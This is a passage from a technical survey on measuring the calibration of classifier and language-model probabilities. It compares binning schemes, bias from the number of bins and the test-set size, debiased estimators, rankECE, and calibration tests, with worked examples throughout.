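Algorithm 1 does not specify what to do when a cut falls between equal predictions, so the ECE can depend on the arbitrary order of the ties. Suppose eight predictions are all 0.9, six of them have label 1, and β is 4. If both predictions with label 0 land in the same bin, the label frequencies are 0.5 and 1, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.25. If each bin gets one of them, both gaps are 0.15 and the ECE is 0.15.

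A tagger's marginal probabilities are rarely exactly tied, but ties are inevitable when q comes from sampling. In Nguyen and O'Connor's coreference test, q is a count out of 1,000 samples, so millions of pairs share only 1,001 possible values.

Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers produce even more ties. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The three most common ratings covered 78% to 92% of each model's answers. GPT-5.2 used only 21 different ratings and chose 95 for 42% of questions, so ten equal-count bins would have to split the answers rated 95 across at least five bins. On a test of general knowledge, changing only the binning scheme, from equal widths to equal counts, lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.051 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.078. When the models used a scale from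 0 to 20, the ECEs from the two schemes differed by less than 0.01 for both models.

A simple solution is to keep equal predictions in the same bin, even if the bins then hold different numbers of predictions. If a model uses only a few values and each occurs often, every value can have its own bin. Gupta and Ramdas instead use randomisation to extend their guarantees to tied scores. This prevents the order of the file from determining the result, but it can still put identical predictions in different bins.

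### Edges and averages

Equal-width schemes need a rule for predictions that fall exactly on the edge between two bins. In the worked example, 0.10 goes into the second bin if each bin includes its lower edge, as Nguyen and O'Connor describe, but into the first if each includes its upper edge, as in Kumar and colleagues' paper. Here the choice doesn't change either error to three decimal places, but it can matter more if many predictions are round numbers.

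With equal-count bins, the edges depend on the data. Kumar and colleagues therefore chose the edges using 5,000 images and measured the calibration error on 25,000 others. This fixes the bins before the measurement, but their counts on the new data are only roughly equal. Algorithm 1 uses the same pairs to choose the edges and measure the error.

Gupta and Ramdas show that using the same data to choose bin edges and estimate label frequencies is less of a problem than it seems. They study histogram binning, a correction method that replaces each prediction with the label frequency of its bin. Choosing the edges requires only the predictions, not the labels. Once the edges are known, the prediction-label pairs strictly between two neighbouring edges behave like independent draws from that part of the population. Splitting the data between the two steps can also make the estimates less accurate.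 In an experiment on credit defaults with 1,000 labelled cases, the corrected probability was within 0.05 of the true frequency about 79% of the time when the method used all the cases for both steps, and about 63% when half of the cases went to choosing the edges. The experiment concerns correction, but a tester who splits the data also has fewer cases for estimating label frequencies.

The tester also has to decide which prediction to compare with the bin's label frequency. Algorithm 1 uses the average prediction. Roelofs and colleagues also define a version that compares the label frequency with each prediction separately. For squared gaps, the two are related by

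$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k\in B_i}(q_k-\hat p_i)^2 = (\hat q_i-\hat p_i)^2 + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k\in B_i}(q_k-\hat q_i)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the bin. Variance is never negative, so the separate comparison never gives a smaller error. In the worked example, the separate comparison raises the equal-count RMS error from 0.111 to 0.163, almost entirely because of the bin from 0.10 to 0.70. It prevents opposite errors from cancelling but counts the spread of the predictions as miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get a positive error in any bin whose predictions differ, so the average is better for wide bins.

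Some equal-width schemes use the bin's midpoint instead of its average prediction. For the six highest predictions in the example, this means comparing the label frequency of 0.833 with 0.95 rather than 0.98, which makes the model look less overconfident than it is.

### Which bins give more accurate results?

The true calibration error of a real model is unknown, so Roelofs and colleagues tested the schemes on simulated data. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence scores and accuracy of ten neural image classifiers, which gave them realistic models with known calibration errors. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets for each model and test-set size, and measured bias as the difference between the average estimate and the true error.

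Equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins for all three bin-based estimators in the study. Roelofs and colleagues attribute this to the skewed scores, which put most predictions in the top equal-width bin and leave too few in the others for good estimates. The advantage was smaller for models trained on ImageNet, whose scores were less skewed. This explanation should apply at least as well to taggers, but the simulations covered only image classifiers and the probability of their first choice.

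By contrast, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, found that simply switching to equal-count bins did not improve estimates of top-label calibration error from small test sets. They trained four types of classifier on artificial data, calculated each one's nearly exact ECE from two million cases, and tried to recover it from samples of 30 to 500. They suggest that adapting the bins to each sample made the estimates more variable. They compared methods by the 95th percentile of the estimation error, which reflects variability as well as bias, so the two studies are compatible. Above 300 cases, many of the methods performed similarly.

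The choice of scheme may matter less for rankings than for absolute values. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict medical risks, calculated ECE both ways for 1,248 groups of results, using ten bins. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.96, but equal-count bins gave a slightly higher average (0.076 against 0.069). In Dai and Wang's comparison, equal-count bins gave lower values. Because the direction of the difference varies, no fixed correction converts one into the other, and ECE values from different schemes are not directly comparable.

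For taggers, equal-count bins are the better default, but they lose detail where predictions are sparse. If only 500 of a tag's predictions lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a single bin of 1,000 may cover that whole range. Overconfidence in one part of the bin can then cancel underconfidence in another. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model predicts 0.25 and 0.75 equally often but the event happens half the time in both cases. Every prediction is off by 0.25, but a single bin shows no error because the average prediction and the event rate are both 0.5.

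This loss matters if someone will act on the uncertain cases, for example by sending every word with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human annotator. A separate bin for that range would measure calibration there directly, although it might need more labelled text for a precise estimate. Nguyen and O'Connor advise looking at the calibration curve as well as the error, because widely spaced points show where the data are too sparse to reveal the curve's shape.

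## How do the number of bins and the size of the test set distort the result?

Algorithm 1 leaves the bin size β to the tester, and Nguyen and O'Connor call choosing it fairly a "major unsolved issue". Bins that are too large make a model look better calibrated than it is because they average real gaps away, which would happen even with an unlimited test set. When bins are too small, each contains few labels, so chance produces gaps that don't exist in the population and the model looks worse calibrated than it is.

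### Wide bins hide real gaps

Opposite errors in the same bin cancel. If half of a bin's predictions are 0.3 too low and the other half are 0.3 too high, the bin shows no gap, even though every prediction is off by 0.3.

Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can only lower the calibration error of a population, never raise it. The proof takes one line. Write g = q − p(q) for the gap at each prediction. The gap that a bin shows is the average of g over its predictions, and for any quantity the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

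$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g^2 \mid \text{bin}]}_{\text{true squared error}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{bin}]\big)^2}_{\text{what the bin shows}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(g \mid \text{bin})}_{\text{what it hides}}$$

Variance is never negative, so the binned error is never larger than the true error. In the example, the average gap is 0 and the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so binning hides the entire error. The same is true of the absolute gaps used in the ECE, because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values.

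The equation also shows that binning hides only the variation within each bin. If a model is overconfident by 0.05 everywhere, the measured error will be 0.05 with any number of bins, even one. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove for top-label calibration that the single-bin error, which is the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, never exceeds its true calibration error. A model with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 84% therefore has a calibration error of at least 0.06.

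A single bin can't measure calibration when the test includes every possible tag. The probabilities of a word's 47 possible tags add up to one, and exactly one tag is correct, so the average prediction and the label frequency are both 1/47, however bad the tagger is.

If the calibration curve is smooth, a few bins are enough to show most of the error. For example, if a model's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the gap between predicted probability and accuracy rises linearly from −0.25 to +0.25, the true RMS error is 0.1443. K equal-width bins hide 1/K² of the squared error, so the measured RMS error is 0.125 with two bins and 0.1436 with ten.

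Much worse cases are possible in theory. Kumar and colleagues show that for any fixed set of bins there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a less extreme example in which the gap alternates between +c and −c. The true RMS error is c, but with K bins and m cycles of alternation, the binned squared error is at most c²K/m. If c is 0.2 and m is 1,000, the binned RMS error with ten bins is at most 0.02. Chatterjee and Barber note that trained classifiers usually have much smoother curves than this.

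Kumar and colleagues found signs that binning hid substantial calibration error in a real model. They used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to held-out labels, to correct the confidence of VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They then measured the RMS calibration error on 25,000 other images using equal-count bins. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02. Finer bins gave higher values, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin value. They found a similar rise on the smaller images of CIFAR-10.

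Wide bins may be especially likely to hide the remaining errors of a corrected model. Platt scaling has only two adjustable parameters, so it can remove a broad trend such as general overconfidence but not small local deviations. The remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy can change sign over a short range of confidence, so wide bins average them away.

### Small bins create gaps by chance

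Now take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of β pairs that all have the same prediction p. Each label is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The label frequency in the bin is the average of β such labels, so its expected value is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/β. The prediction is exactly right, which means the expected squared gap is just this variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q-\hat p)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

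The square root of this formula is the standard error given earlier for a bin's label frequency. For a calibrated model, it is also the typical size of the gap:

| Pairs in bin (β) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.099 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The values of 200 and 5,000 come from Nguyen and O'Connor, who used bins of at least 200 pairs in all their experiments and set β to 5,000 for the main ones. They justify the minimum by saying that it makes the normal approximation in their confidence intervals accurate. Chance gaps are still not negligible in bins of 200, since an apparent error of 0.035 would matter in many comparisons.

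For a whole test set, we average the squared gaps over the bins. With n pairs in K equal-count bins, β is n/K, and a calibrated model has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{K}{n}\times \text{average of } q(1-q)$$

If the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of q(1 − q) is 1/6 and the expected squared error is K/(6n). Chatterjee and Barber prove the corresponding result for equal-width bins. Their exact formula has an extra factor for empty bins, but this factor is almost exactly 1 unless the bins are very sparse. With 15 bins and a perfectly calibrated model, the square root of K/(6n) is 0.11 for 200 pairs and 0.016 for 10,000.

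Chatterjee and Barber also show that for any model, calibrated or not, and any bins fixed in advance, the average squared estimate differs from the population's binned squared error by at most K/n. The distortion therefore approaches zero if the test set grows faster than the number of bins.

Chance gaps also make the ImageNet result harder to interpret, because finer bins raise an uncorrected estimate even if they uncover no further miscalibration. With 25,000 images, chance alone can produce an RMS error of up to 0.012 with 15 bins and 0.032 with 100 bins. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is strong evidence of hidden error only if it is larger than chance would produce.

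For the pooled test of all 47 tags, chance gives a calibrated tagger an apparent RMS error of at most 0.002 when β = 5,000. This is because the average of q(1 − q) for such a tagger can't exceed the variance of the labels, which is 1/47 × 46/47 = 0.021. The calculation assumes that pairs are independent, which is only approximately true for words from the same article.

### Calibrated models that look badly calibrated

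Roelofs and colleagues also applied their simulation method to a perfectly calibrated model, with confidence scores distributed like those of ResNet-110, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They drew a million test sets of 200 cases each and measured the RMS calibration error with 15 equal-width bins. The true error was zero, but the estimates were systematically too large. Averaging over many test sets doesn't remove this bias because the estimate can't fall below zero, so there are no underestimates to offset the overestimates.

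The distortion was smaller with larger test sets. Roelofs and colleagues report that with 5,000 cases, the estimate for a calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points. This agrees with the formula for evenly spread predictions, which gives √(15/30,000) = 0.022.

Real models usually have some true error as well. Squared errors add up approximately like this:

$$\text{expected estimate}^2 \approx \text{true error}^2 - \text{hidden part} + \text{chance part}$$

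Suppose chance alone would produce an error of 0.035, and binning hides none of the true error. A model with a true error of 0.10 then gets an estimate of about √(0.10² + 0.035²) = 0.106. Chance adds only 0.006 to its score, compared with 0.035 for a perfectly calibrated model. Roelofs and colleagues also found in simulations that the bias grew as the true error shrank. The estimate is therefore least reliable for well-calibrated models, including those that have just been corrected.

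In another of their simulations with 200 cases, an estimated error of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. Adding the squares of the true error and the error due to chance gives a similar result. For evenly spread predictions and 15 bins, a true error of 0.05 produces an estimate of about √(0.05² + 0.112²) = 0.12, most of which comes from chance.

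The distortion can also lead to a poor choice of correction method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on each of ten image classifiers. The method that looked best under the standard binned estimate was also best under their best approximation of the true error for only three of the ten classifiers.

Even averaged over test sets, the ECE can be higher or lower than the true calibration error, so it is not a safe upper or lower limit. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) prove in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that this average is at least as high as the population's binned error, but the binned error may itself be lower than the true error.

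### Rules for the number of bins

The simplest rule is to always use the same number of bins, usually 10 or 15. The chance error then shrinks as the test set grows, but the hidden error remains. Fixing the number of pairs per bin instead makes the bins narrower as the test set grows, which reduces the hidden error but not the chance error.

A compromise is to let the number of bins grow more slowly than the test set. Futami and Fujisawa derive such a rule for the ECE. They assume that label frequency changes by at most L times the change in prediction. With K equal-width bins and n test examples, the hidden error is then at most (1 + L)/K, and the average distortion from chance is at most √(2K ln 2/n). Increasing K lowers the first limit and raises the second, and their sum is smallest when K is proportional to the cube root of n.

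The next table compares the three rules for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions. Each entry is the RMS calibration error that would be measured through chance alone, √(K/(6n)).

| Test-set size (n) | 15 bins | Cube root of n, rounded down | 20 pairs per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.112 | 0.065 (5 bins) | 0.091 (10 bins) |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.041 (10 bins) | 0.091 (50 bins) |
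| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.019 (21 bins) | 0.091 (500 bins) |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 (46 bins) | 0.091 (5,000 bins) |

The cube-root rule describes how K should grow with n, but it doesn't give the best K for a particular test set. With L = 1, n = 1,000 and K = 10, the two limits add up to 0.32, which is larger than most calibration errors people want to measure. Halving the combined limit takes eight times as much labelled data. Futami and Fujisawa's analysis covers only absolute gaps. For squared gaps on a smooth curve, the hidden part shrinks roughly as 1/K² and the chance part grows as K/n, so balancing them again makes K grow as the cube root of n.

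Nguyen and O'Connor's bin size of β = 5,000 gives more bins than this rule for their pooled test (313 instead of 116) and fewer for their tests of single tags (6 instead of 32). Their plot for singular nouns nearly matches the rule, with 33 bins of about 1,000 words. Using 5,000 everywhere keeps the typical chance gap to at most 0.007 for every tag, but six bins can hide much of a tag's miscalibration.

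Chatterjee and Barber tested setting K to 10, √n, the cube root of n, and n/20. In simulations with known calibration curves, ten bins failed when the curve had many bumps or oscillations. The n/20 rule had a persistent bias, as expected from the table above. The other two rules gave good estimates with enough data, but needed more for more complicated curves.

The results also varied between language models. Chatterjee and Barber tested four pretrained sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of them, one trained on tweets and one on multilingual star ratings, but gave inconsistent results for the two trained on film reviews. For the film-review classifiers, the cube-root rule also had a noticeable bias, while the estimate with √n bins gradually approached the reference value. That reference was a corrected binned estimate from 50,000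 reviews, so it only approximated the true error.

Another option is to require a minimum number of pairs in each bin. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of small classifiers trained on labels from a language model, leaves bins with fewer than nine items out of its calibration curves. This removes the most erratic points, but a bin with nine items and a label frequency near 0.5 still has a standard error of 0.17. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 at p = 0.5 takes 0.25/0.02² = 625 pairs per bin, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500. If sparse bins are also left out of the error score, the score no longer covers the predictions in them.

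The best number of bins depends on the calibration curve that the tester is trying to measure, so no rule suits every model. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number with the least bias increased with the size of the test set and also depended on the binning scheme, the scores and the true calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores, it was four or fewer, because such a model has no gaps between confidence and accuracy and additional bins only add noise. A model with many local deviations needs far more bins, but the tester doesn't know in advance which kind of model it is.

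Detecting that some miscalibration exists can justify many more bins than estimating its size. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) studies the related problem of checking predicted distributions for continuous quantities such as temperature. In one example with 5,000 test cases and miscalibration that oscillates 50 times, Kipnis calculates that a test can use up to 303 bins and still keep the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates at 10%. The cube root of 5,000 is only 17, and each of 17 bins would average over almost three full oscillations.

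Adding bins can also have irregular effects when a model uses only a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varied the number of equal-width bins from 5 to 50 for GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a general-knowledge test. Between 10 and 20 bins, the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value. Because many answers share the same confidence value, a small change in the bin edges can move a large group of them into another bin.

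This sensitivity can change which correction method appears to work best. Nixon and colleagues ranked several methods on an image classifier using different numbers of bins, and the rankings were much more stable with equal-count than with equal-width bins. They recommend equal-count bins partly for this reason. The chance error remains even when the rankings are stable, and reporting the result for several values of K is still worthwhile.

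### Test sets of different sizes

A calibration error measured on 200 cases isn't directly comparable with one measured on 10,000. With 15 bins and evenly spread predictions, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.11 on the first test set and 0.016 on the second. From the scores alone, a reader might conclude that its calibration was seven times worse on the smaller set.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured this effect on real data. It drew 100 random subsets of each size from WinoBias, a collection of 771 sentences about people in different occupations, and calculated the ECE of DeepSeek-8B on each subset.

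| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean falls by only 0.023 because the model is badly miscalibrated, so real gaps between confidence and accuracy make up most of the score. The mean would have fallen further for a well-calibrated model. The standard deviations for the larger subsets somewhat understate how much the score would vary on new data, since any two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences share at least 229.

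The problem is worst when researchers divide a test set into small groups. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a news article is positive, negative or neutral about a particular person or organisation. Their Bosnian group had 15 items and an ECE of 36.51 percentage points, while the other groups and datasets had ECEs between 2.97 and 9.83. With only 15 items, one more correct answer changes the accuracy by almost seven points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 19 points if its 15 predictions fell evenly into five bins between 0.5 and 1. The researchers rightly call the Bosnian value too unstable to support a conclusion about the group.

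Using test sets of equal size makes comparisons fairer but doesn't guarantee a fair result. For example, suppose two perfectly calibrated models are tested on the same 1,000 cases with 15 equal-count bins. One mostly predicts probabilities near 0 or 1, with an average q(1 − q) of 0.02, where q is the predicted probability. The other mostly predicts intermediate probabilities, with an average of 0.2. Their expected squared errors from chance are 0.0003 and 0.003, so their RMS errors would be about 0.017 and 0.055. The first model therefore appears about three times better calibrated, although neither has any true calibration error.

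To compare test sets of different sizes, a tester can draw many random subsets of the larger set, each the size of the smaller one, and average their scores, using the same number of bins throughout. The tester can also calculate the error that chance alone would produce if the model were perfectly calibrated. For equal-count bins, this requires only K, n and the average of q(1 − q), so the tester can do it before seeing any labels. If the measured error is close to that value, the data give little evidence of miscalibration, though wide bins may still hide some.

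## Can the distortion be corrected, or bins avoided?

A tester can estimate how much of a binned calibration error comes from chance and subtract it. Recovering the errors that wide bins hide is harder, because it requires an assumption about the shape of the calibration curve.

### Subtracting the noise

In a bin of β pairs with label frequency p, chance adds about p(1 − p)/β to the expected squared gap. The tester doesn't know p but can estimate it from the observed label frequency. Kumar and colleagues trace this correction to two 2012 papers on weather forecasting, one by Bröcker and one by Ferro and Fricker. The debiased estimate of the squared calibration error is

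$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{n_i}{N}\left[(\hat q_i-\hat p_i)^2-\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{n_i-1}\right]$$

The divisor is nᵢ − 1 because p̂(1 − p̂) is, on average, only (nᵢ − 1)/nᵢ times the value it estimates. If all the predictions in a bin are equal, the formula subtracts the right amount on average. If they differ and the model is calibrated, it subtracts too much by the variance of the predictions divided by nᵢ, which is negligible in narrow bins.

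The earlier worked example had 14 pairs in equal-count bins of 4, 4 and 6. Their squared gaps, weighted by bin size, added up to 0.1716. The noise terms for the three bins are 0, 0.333 and 0.167, which total 0.5. The debiased estimate of the squared error is therefore (0.1716 − 0.5)/14 = −0.023. A true squared error can't be negative, so a tester would normally report zero. The original RMS error of 0.111 was no larger than chance could easily produce. However, replacing every negative estimate with zero brings some upward bias back into the average of many tests.

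The formula needs at least two pairs in every bin and works only for squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for the absolute gaps used in the ECE. This correction did well in their experiments, but there is no proof that it works.

Their main theoretical result is about how many labels a tester needs to estimate a model's squared calibration error to within half of its true value. If the model can output B different probabilities, all reasonably common, then apart from a logarithmic factor the uncorrected estimate needs a number of labels proportional to B, and the debiased estimate a number proportional to √B.

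The difference arises because the errors left after the subtraction tend to cancel when averaged over bins. With n pairs in B equal-count bins, chance inflates each squared gap by an amount proportional to B/n. These amounts are all positive, so averaging over the bins doesn't reduce them. After the subtraction, each bin still has a random error of about the same size, but these errors are independent and average zero. Averaging B of them makes the typical error √B times smaller, so it is proportional to √B/n.

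For example, if a calibrated model's 10,000 predictions are spread evenly over 100 bins, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.0017, equivalent to an RMS error of 0.041. The debiased estimate averages about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0003.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier whose outputs they had limited to 10 or 100 values per class. They measured its squared calibration error on 7,000 images, then estimated that error from smaller random samples of the same images. The debiased estimates were closer to the measured error than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or 100 values per class.

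### Why some assumption is necessary

The debiased estimator removes noise but still averages the real gaps within each bin. It measures the full calibration error only if the gap is roughly constant across each bin, and we can't confirm this from the data for a model with a continuous range of outputs.

Chatterjee and Barber adapt a 2024 theorem by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates to show that no estimator avoids the problem. The proof compares two populations. In the first, a model's predictions all lie close to some value c and never repeat, and the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that each event it gives probability q happens with probability q.

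The second population is a huge but finite collection of cases drawn from the first, with their labels fixed. Each value of q belongs to a single case, so the label frequency at each q is either 0 or 1. The true squared error is therefore the average of (q − y)², or about c(1 − c).

A tester who draws a much smaller sample will almost never see the same case twice, so samples from the two populations look the same. Any estimator must therefore have nearly the same average for both, although the correct answers are 0 and c(1 − c), so its average is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2 for one of them. When c is 0.5, this error is 0.125 on the squared scale, however large the test set.

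A real tagger is very unlikely to have such a jagged calibration curve, but no finite test set can rule it out. The theorem means that no test-set size is large enough for every population, though an estimator may still approach the truth for any one population as the test set grows.

One way around the theorem is to make the model output only a fixed set of probabilities. Each one then recurs, so the tester can estimate its label frequency directly. Kumar and colleagues' correction method does this by fitting a smooth correction function to labelled data, dividing the corrected probabilities into equal-count bins, and replacing each probability with its bin's average. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 100 bins per class, this gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning. However, cases with slightly different probabilities now receive the same one, which can worsen the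 Brier score.

### Adding bins while the frequencies rise

Roelofs and colleagues assume that events given higher probabilities really do happen more often. If so, any fall in label frequency from one bin to the next is noise, and a tester can use it as a sign that the bins are too small. Their "monotonic sweep" starts with one bin and adds one at a time until a label frequency is lower than the one before it. It then calculates the ordinary binned error with the last number of bins that passed:

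$$b^*=\max\{\,b : \hat p_1\le\hat p_2\le\dots\le\hat p_{b'}\ \text{for every } b'\le b\,\}$$

For the 14 pairs above, two equal-count bins have label frequencies of 1/7 and 6/7. Three bins of 5, 5 and 4 pairs have frequencies of 0, 0.80 and 0.75, so the sweep returns to two bins and gives an RMS error of 0.059. If the three bins had 5, 4 and 5 pairs instead, the frequencies would be 0, 0.75 and 0.80, and the sweep would continue. On a small test set, moving one pair to another bin can change the number of bins.

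Roelofs and colleagues argue that the true curve should rise for models trained by maximum likelihood, the standard method for neural classifiers. Their argument applies to unlimited data from the same source as the training text. A tagger used on a new kind of text could have a true curve that dips, for example if many of its predictions at 90% confidence are for a common word used in an unfamiliar way. The sweep would then stop too early and hide some of the error.

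In simulations modelled on real image classifiers, the sweep with equal-count bins had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator with 15 equal-count bins. The sweep also identified the best correction method for seven of the ten image classifiers, including the three for which the standard binned estimate also did so.

These results may overstate how well the sweep works, because Roelofs and colleagues fitted only curves that always rise to the real data, which made the sweep's assumption true by construction. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had significantly less bias than the sweep, so it is the safer choice for a newly corrected model.

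### Multiplying neighbouring errors

Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, doesn't require choosing a number of bins. The tester sorts the pairs by q, calculates each error e = y − q, multiplies each error by the next one in the list, and adds up the products:

$$\text{rankECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e_{(i)}\,e_{(i+1)}$$

Despite its name, it estimates the squared calibration error, so its square root is comparable with the RMS error.

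The squared error of a single event includes label noise of p(1 − p) on average, where p is the label frequency. To remove it, take two independent events with the same q and p, and multiply their errors. Because the labels are independent, the expected product is the product of the expected errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-q)(y'-q)]=(p-q)(p-q)=(p-q)^2$$

The noise term has disappeared. Exact repeats of q are rare, so rankECE uses neighbours in the sorted list, whose predictions are almost equal. The table shows the calculation for five pairs:

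| Prediction | Label | Error | Product with next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.280 |
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | +0.560 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.080 |
| 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.005 |
| 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 | |
| Total | | | 0.205 |

The estimate is 0.205/5 = 0.041, equivalent to an RMS error of 0.20. Squaring each error instead would give the Brier score, 0.26. Most of the positive total comes from the two neighbouring events that did not happen. If the event given a probability of 0.80 had happened, the estimate would have been −0.079.

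A single estimate can therefore be negative, but Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average over many test sets lies between zero and the true squared error. The shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total distance the gap between prediction and label frequency moves up and down as q goes from 0 to 1. The rankECE method relies on V being small compared with n.

This allows much rougher curves than binning does. In the earlier example, where the gap alternates 1,000 times between +0.2 and −0.2, ten bins give an RMS error of at most 0.02. V is at most 800, so with 100,000 pairs the average of rankECE corresponds to an RMS error between 0.18 and the true value of 0.20. With only 100 pairs, neighbouring predictions are several cycles apart, so rankECE also fails, giving at most 0.014.

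In a bin of two pairs with the same prediction, the debiased squared gap is the product of their two errors. This makes rankECE closely related to debiased binning with overlapping bins of two, which explains its fine resolution and its main weakness, high variance. For a calibrated model with 10,000 evenly spread predictions, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, compared with 0.00008 for the debiased estimate with ten bins. If the curve is smooth, the ten-bin estimate is much more precise.

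In their experiment on Amazon reviews, Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with uncorrected binned estimates, averaging each over 100 samples. RankECE was substantially closer to the reference value for all four sentiment classifiers, and they found the same pattern on Yelp reviews. However, averages show bias better than they show how much an estimate from a single test set could vary. The reference was itself a debiased binned estimate, so these experiments also can't show whether rankECE detects errors that such an estimate misses.

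When predictions are tied, Chatterjee and Barber either order them at random or average over all their possible orders, and they give a simple formula for the average. This makes the method usable for language models that give many answers the same confidence. The derivation assumes independent labels, so several words from one sentence with nearly equal probabilities could distort the result.

### Testing for perfect calibration

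Sometimes the question is only whether a model is miscalibrated at all. With at least four pairs, the average of rankECE over test sets is zero if and only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Each product then has an expected value of zero and a variance of about q²(1 − q)², and the products are uncorrelated. For a large test set, the statistic

$$z=\frac{\sqrt n\;\text{rankECE}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i q_i^2(1-q_i)^2}}$$

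approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the model is calibrated. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects perfect calibration when z is above 1.645. The five pairs in the table give z = 0.55, although five is too few for the normal approximation.

With 1,000 evenly spread predictions, rankECE has to exceed 0.0095 to indicate miscalibration, which is equivalent to an RMS error of 0.097. With 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.0030, or an RMS error of 0.055. Chatterjee and Barber also give a version whose false-alarm guarantee holds for small test sets. Its threshold for 1,000 such predictions is higher, at 0.025, so it misses more real miscalibration.

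In simulations, the large-sample test detected miscalibration about as often as an established test that compares every pair of predictions. For 500 cases, the large-sample test took 0.025 milliseconds and the established test took 60.

Small errors are hard to detect with other methods too. Roelofs and colleagues simulated tests using the standard binned error and the monotonic sweep. The sweep missed fewer miscalibrated models, but both needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect an error only if it exceeded 10%.

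A narrower test checks only for overconfidence in the model's chosen answers. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of answers. The result averages 1 for a calibrated model, and higher values suggest overconfidence. Of the two earlier taggers that each make 30 errors in 1,000 words, the one with a confidence of 0.97 scores 30/(1,000 × 0.03) = 1. The one with a confidence of 0.999 scores 30/(1,000 × 0.001) = 30, although its ECE is only 0.029. Overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another, so this ratio doesn't fully measure calibration. It is also undefined if any confidence is exactly 1.

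### Fitting the curve

Another alternative to bins is estimating the calibration curve with a regression method. Kernel smoothing estimates the label frequency at q as a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on nearby predictions. It assumes that the curve is smooth, and the tester has to choose how far "nearby" extends, much like choosing a bin width. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel method had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. They concluded that its rule for setting the width had worked on the artificial data in its original paper but didn't carry over. A later method, smooth ECE, sets the width automatically. According to *V-ECE*, smooth ECE reports a smoothed quantity and gives no one-sided bound on the true ECE.

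Isotonic regression assumes only that the calibration curve never falls. It starts with every pair in its own group and merges neighbouring groups whenever the label frequency would drop from one to the next, so the data determine the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues used it in 2021 to draw calibration curves called CORP diagrams. The corresponding error score is the Brier score of the original predictions minus the Brier score of the fitted frequencies.

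For the five pairs in the table, the labels in order are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The first three merge into a group with a frequency of 1/3, and the last two each have a frequency of 1. The Brier score falls from 0.261 to 0.133, so the estimated squared error is 0.127, three times the rankECE value. This kind of estimate tends to be too high because the fitted curve follows chance patterns in the labels used to score it.

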